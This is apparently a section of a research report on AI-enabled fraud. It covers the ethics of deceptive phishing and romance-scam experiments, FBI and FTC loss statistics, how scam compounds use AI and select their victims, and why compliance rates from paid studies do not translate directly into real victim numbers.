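The case for hiding a test is that people behave differently when they know about it. Heiding and colleagues thought that any mention of phishing or click tracking would make participants suspicious and skew the results. The voice-call experiment supports this, since disclosure fell by more than half as the warnings became more explicit. The ethics board for the seven-day experiment agreed that telling participants about the AI would have invalidated the research, that no honest design would have worked, and that the risk was no greater than in everyday online messaging.

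One objection is that participants cannot properly consent to a test they don't know about. Someone who agrees to receive marketing emails has not agreed to be tested on whether they can spot a fraud. Debriefing corrects the false belief, but by then it is too late for them to decline the test.

A week of friendly conversation also carries a risk that a single phishing email does not, which is that participants become attached to someone who doesn't exist. One participant in the seven-day experiment wrote afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real". Gressel and colleagues screened people for distress before the study, had staff read the messages twice a day and let participants delete their data afterwards. They report no cases of distress. A more realistic experiment would be hard to approve, because the most effective romance scams last for months and cause the attachment that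 the researchers were trying to limit.

The employees at TU Braunschweig had even less choice, because the university administration and the staff committee had approved the training for them. The researchers analysed clicks only in aggregate, so that nobody could identify who had clicked. An employer is more justified in running such a test than an outside researcher, because staff who fall for a real attack can expose everyone's data. Testing members of the public in the same way would be much harder to justify.

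Testing people without any consent would remove the last sign that a study was under way. It would also reach people who never volunteer for research, including some who may be especially vulnerable to fraud. But those people could not refuse, and researchers could not screen them for distress beforehand. If the experiment became known, people might trust genuine strangers less. They might also trust researchers less, as the deceived participants in Gneezy's review did.

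As a compromise, Prolific lets people give general consent to studies that may deceive them. This respects their choice, but it may attract people who don't mind being tricked or who enjoy looking for the trick. All the participants in the voice-call experiment had given this consent, so even the group with the mildest instructions had some reason to be on guard.

A longer delay between consent and the test might make these studies more realistic while still getting people's consent. Researchers could ask people to agree to one harmless test of their online behaviour at some point in the next year, and pay them immediately. By the time a message arrived six months later, most would probably have stopped thinking about the test. The researchers could then compare how people responded to messages from an AI and from a human, when those people had agreed to a test but had little reason to suspect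 that the message was part of it.

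## What records of real scams show about the gap

Official scam records cover only people who noticed a fraud and reported it. They show roughly how much scams cost and which kinds take the most money, but they can't provide a compliance rate.

### Losses in 2025

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 1,008,597 complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025. Losses totalled $20.9 billion, 26 per cent more than in 2024. The table shows the average loss per complaint for some of the main types.

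| Type of crime | Complaints | Losses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise (redirecting a company's payments) | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |
| Fake technical or customer support | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | $44,700 |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,100 |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $798 million | $24,600 |
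| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,100 |
| Charity fraud | 662 | $8 million | $11,900 |

Recorded losses from phishing are low partly because the FBI assigns each complaint only one crime type. A complaint about a phishing email that led to investment fraud may therefore count only as investment fraud.

Charity fraud, which donation experiments most resemble, makes up about 0.04 per cent of the recorded losses. The true share is probably higher, since people who give to a fake charity may never find out. Even so, a task in which participants decide whether to invest is more like the scams that account for most of the losses.

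A few very large losses raise these averages far above what a typical victim loses. About a million people reported imposter scams to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, in 2025. According to Quartz (2026), roughly four in five lost nothing, and the median loss among the rest was $700. Total losses were $3.5 billion, so the average among those who lost money was about $17,500, or 25 times the median. *Top Ten Scams of 2025*, which covers complaints to the consumer website Fraud.org, gives medians of $30,000 for investment scams, $15,000 for friendship and sweetheart scams and $2,060 for phishing. Even $700 is over a hundred times the maximum of £4 that participants could give away in the first petition experiment.

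The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), a statement to Congress, lists 3 million fraud reports and $15.9 billion in losses for 2025. Adding these to the FBI's totals would count some people twice, because the FTC's database includes complaints from the FBI. In *Government-wide Strategy Expeditiously Needed to Counter Scams*, Bagdoyan (2026) of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, explains that US agencies have no common definition of a scam and no single estimate of how many occur.

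### Victims who don't report

The FTC cites research finding that only 4.8 per cent of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau (a private complaints organisation). Allowing for this underreporting, the FTC estimates that fraud may have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, about 16 times the reported losses.

Such estimates are very uncertain. For Americans aged 60 and over, the FTC's range for 2024 runs from $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*. The estimate depends heavily on whether people who lose more are more likely to report it. If 5 per cent of victims report regardless of how much they lost, true losses are 20 times the reported ones. But if half of those with the largest losses report, their true losses, which make up much of the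 total, are only twice the reported ones.

Some victims can't report a scam because they don't know they are in one. In 2025, FBI agents contacted 3,780 people they had identified as victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78 per cent didn't know they were being defrauded. One was about to sell her house to invest another $500,000.

The records also show that 27 per cent of people who reported a fraud to the FTC in 2023 said they had lost money, and 38 per cent in 2024. These are not compliance rates, which would require knowing how many people the scammers contacted. Scammers may have become more persuasive, but the percentage would also rise if fewer people reported failed attempts.

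### Why the records say little about AI

The FBI classed 22,364 complaints in 2025 as related to AI, about 2 per cent of the total. The losses reported in them came to $893 million, or 4 per cent of all reported losses. The FBI includes a complaint in this category if it refers to AI at all.

This count could be too low, because someone who chatted for weeks with an AI posing as a person would have no reason to mention AI. It could also be too high, because someone who paid for a trading robot that didn't exist might well mention AI even if a human wrote every message.

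Investment fraud accounted for 71 per cent of the AI-related losses. The average loss in AI-related investment complaints was about $145,000, compared with $117,000 in other investment complaints. In romance and confidence fraud, however, the average loss was smaller in AI-related complaints ($30,000) than in others ($40,000). The records therefore don't show that AI makes scams more costly in general.

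The FBI notes that AI-related complaints make up only a small part of investment losses, and concludes that many victims don't realise AI may be involved. The small share could also mean that most investment scams use little AI. The Consumer Federation of America (2026), an advocacy group, estimates the true cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, about seven times the FBI's figure. Its estimate for all online scams and crimes is also about seven times the FBI's, so the AI estimate seems to be the FBI's number scaled up for under-reporting rather than a separate measurement.

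Scam workers know more than their victims about how scams use AI. Alongside their seven-day messaging experiment, Gressel and colleagues interviewed people who had worked in romance-baiting operations in Southeast Asia. From late 2024, they asked 34 of these workers about AI, and all 34 said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mostly to polish their writing, translate messages and draft replies from the chat history. Fewer than 35 per cent described early attempts at automation, such as one worker using AI to chat with several victims at once. The researchers found interviewees through charities, survivor networks and contacts in the field, so they may not be typical of scam workers in general.

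If other operations work similarly, AI plays some part in far more than 2 per cent of cases, though that part may be only translation. Even a complete record of AI use couldn't show how many victims would have paid a scammer who didn't use AI, because there is no comparison group.

### How scammers choose their victims

Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders. 115 were low-level workers, most of them trafficking survivors, and 30 had more senior or specialised roles, such as team leader or money launderer. The insiders described a three-stage operation.

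Workers first contact large numbers of people, for example with a text that seems meant for someone else. In the first few conversations they must find out the person's job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience, and the team then decides whether to continue. The team looks for people who have money and are receptive, which can mean lonely, eager to reply or not very sceptical. Workers drop those who have little money, seldom reply or keep raising doubts.

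The second stage lasts for weeks or months. The worker sends frequent personal messages while posing as someone attractive and wealthy, and gradually begins to offer investment advice. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 per cent of the staff worked on the first two stages.

Once the victim trusts the worker, senior staff take over. They get the victim to put money into a fake investment platform, which soon shows a profit. The victim can often withdraw some of the money at this point. The scammers then press for much larger sums, and when the victim tries to withdraw those, they invent fees or claim that the account is frozen. The FBI describes much the same sequence, based on victims' complaints.

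A careful person might invest a small sum and check that they can withdraw it before risking more. Scammers defeat this precaution by allowing early withdrawals. In the rule for when people comply, a successful withdrawal lowers the perceived chance of fraud just before the possible loss becomes large.

Insiders also said that the last stage was too important to leave to AI. They said cost was the main obstacle to automating the earlier stages, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a model. Gressel and colleagues expect that to change as models get cheaper.

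A participant in a paid study who doubts everything the chatbot says stays in the sample and counts as a refusal, whereas a scam worker would have dropped the same person before anyone mentioned money. The people who reach the last stage of a scam are therefore much more likely to pay than an average study participant, even if the scammer is no more persuasive than the chatbot.

Fake cryptocurrency investments, the kind of fraud these operations run, accounted for $7.2 billion of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, over a third of the total. Victims aged 60 and over lost about $202,000 per complaint, compared with $25,000 for people in their twenties. Older people tend to have more savings, so some of this gap would exist even if scammers chose their targets at random. Bagdoyan cites a 2024 Department of Justice study that found people over and under 60 experience fraud at the same rate,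 although older victims are more likely to lose large amounts. Scammers may therefore care more about how much a person has to lose than about how easy they are to fool.

Scammers also return to people who have already paid. The FBI received 10,516 complaints about recovery scams, in which someone offers to get a victim's lost cryptocurrency back for a fee.

### Messages, replies and payments

An example with invented numbers shows which part of a scam a paid study can observe. A criminal sends 1,000,000 messages. If 0.5 per cent of people reply and 2 per cent of those who reply pay, the criminal has 5,000 conversations and 100 victims, or one victim for every 10,000 messages.

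Everyone in a paid study is already in a conversation, so its compliance rate corresponds to the 2 per cent among people who replied to the scam, not the one in 10,000 among everyone contacted. However, most participants probably resemble the 995,000 people who didn't reply, so the study mostly measures compliance among people who would be unlikely to enter the conversation in a real scam.

Even if a new AI triples the compliance rate in a study, it may not triple the number of victims, depending on what else changes.

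| Case | Conversations | Share who pay | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5,000 | 2% | 100 |
| The AI triples the share who pay | 5,000 | 6% | 300 |
| It does so, but its opening message gets fewer replies (0.2%) | 2,000 | 6% | 120 |
| It does so, but human supervisors have time for only a third of the conversations | 1,667 | 6% | 100 |
| It is no more persuasive, but sends three times as many messages | 15,000 | 2% | 300 |

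The number of victims triples only if the new AI gets as many replies, can handle as many conversations and has the same proportional effect on people who answer strangers' messages as on study participants. The AI also can't triple a rate that is already high. If 60 of 100 carefully chosen people pay at the last stage of a romance-baiting scam, an AI that persuaded everyone would add only 40.

The effect in the last row of the table would not show up in a paid study. An AI that translates messages into Spanish or Arabic could greatly increase the number of people a scammer can reach, even if it is no more persuasive than the scammer. The new targets might be less likely to pay, in which case the number of victims would increase less than threefold.

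Banks stop some fraudulent payments before the money is lost. In 2025, the FBI intervened in 3,900 cases of fraudulent transfers and got banks to freeze $679 million of the $1.16 billion involved. If banks stop the same share of payments however many people pay, tripling the number who pay still triples the number who lose money.

### Why an implausible opening can pay

Few people reply to scam emails, yet some scammers send messages that almost nobody would believe. Cormac Herley (2012), in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?*, explains that this helps them avoid spending time on people who never pay. Sending an email costs almost nothing, but every reply takes time to handle. An absurd story about a fortune in a foreign bank puts off sceptics at the start, so most of those who reply are unusually trusting.

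More invented numbers show how this can raise profits. Each conversation costs the scammer $20 in labour, and each victim pays $2,000.

| | Plausible opening | Implausible opening |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to 1,000,000 messages | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of those who pay | 2% | 8% |
| Victims | 100 | 80 |
| Income | $200,000 | $160,000 |
| Cost of conversations | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| Profit | $100,000 | $140,000 |

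Fewer people fall for the implausible message, but it makes more money. Paid participants asked to rate the two messages would probably find the plausible one more convincing, and researchers might wrongly conclude that it was the better choice for a criminal.

Herley models what would be profitable for scammers, but doesn't establish what they intend. The operations that Gressel and colleagues describe open with plausible messages, then filter people by asking questions. That could also fit Herley's model, because with forced labour each conversation costs the operators little.

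AI could make conversations cheaper still. If a conversation costs $1 instead of $20, the plausible opening earns $195,000 and the implausible one $159,000, so it no longer pays to put off sceptics. Scammers would then have reason to spend time on ordinary people they now ignore, which would make results from ordinary study participants more relevant to fraud.

### Exposure and persuasiveness

Political campaigns also have to reach people before they can persuade them. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between receiving a message and accepting it. Most studies of AI persuasion measure only acceptance, because participants have to read or watch what the researchers show them.

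In two experiments with 10,417 people, Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with videos that argued for the same policies. The chatbots used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now long out of date. In the first experiment, the chatbot raised support for pro-immigration policies by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and a three-minute video raised it by 0.35. In the second, the chatbot did no better than 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements.

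The researchers then added the cost of getting voters' attention and estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. Yet they concluded that chatbots posed little additional threat at the time, because it was hard to get large numbers of voters to talk to one. Hackenburg and colleagues have since found that a newer AI is more persuasive than humans in conversation, but it can still only persuade people who are willing to talk to it. Ben Tappin argued in December 2025 that AI's influence on politics depends more on exposure than on persuasiveness.

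Both arguments concern politics, but the cost of reaching people limits scammers much less than it limits campaigns. A campaign needs many voters and can't afford to spend much on each, while a fraudster can make a living from a few victims. If each message costs one cent, the scammer in the first example spends $100 on messages for every victim. That is as much as Chen and colleagues' estimate for persuading a voter by ordinary methods, but a small fraction of the median loss of $30,000 in Fraud.org's investment complaints.

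The number of victims still depends on how many people scammers can reach. In 2025 reports to the FTC, scammers most often made contact by text message, but contact through social media led to the largest losses, at over $2 billion. Making it harder for scammers to reach people on social media might prevent more losses than making chatbots somewhat less persuasive.

### Average risk and the risk to selected victims

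Investment fraud is rare in any one year. Even if 30 people had lost money for every one who complained to the FBI in 2025, there would have been about 2.2 million victims, fewer than 1 in 100 Americans. In the finance experiments at Google DeepMind, about 60 per cent of those who talked with the AI invested their extra £1. That rate is far too high to forecast how many people in the general public will fall for an investment scam, because most never get into a conversation with a scammer.

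The average rate may still understate the risk for the few people whom scammers select. Imagine 1,000 people, of whom 980 have a 1 per cent chance of paying a scammer who talks to them and 20 have a 60 per cent chance. About 22 of the 1,000 would pay, so the average rate is 2.2 per cent. That is about twice the risk for the 980 and less than a twentieth of the risk for the 20. A scammer who can pick out those 20 would get about 12 of the 22 victims from 2 per cent of the conversations.

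Time adds to the difference. If a person had a 2 per cent chance each day of giving in, and the days were independent, they would have about a 45 per cent chance of giving in within 30 days. Real days aren't independent, since someone who has refused many times will probably refuse again. But a scammer who spends the month building trust may make each request more likely to succeed than the one before.

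Interviews and complaints can't show how large the high-risk group is or how likely its members are to pay. A larger paid study might not show this either, because it may recruit few people from that group.
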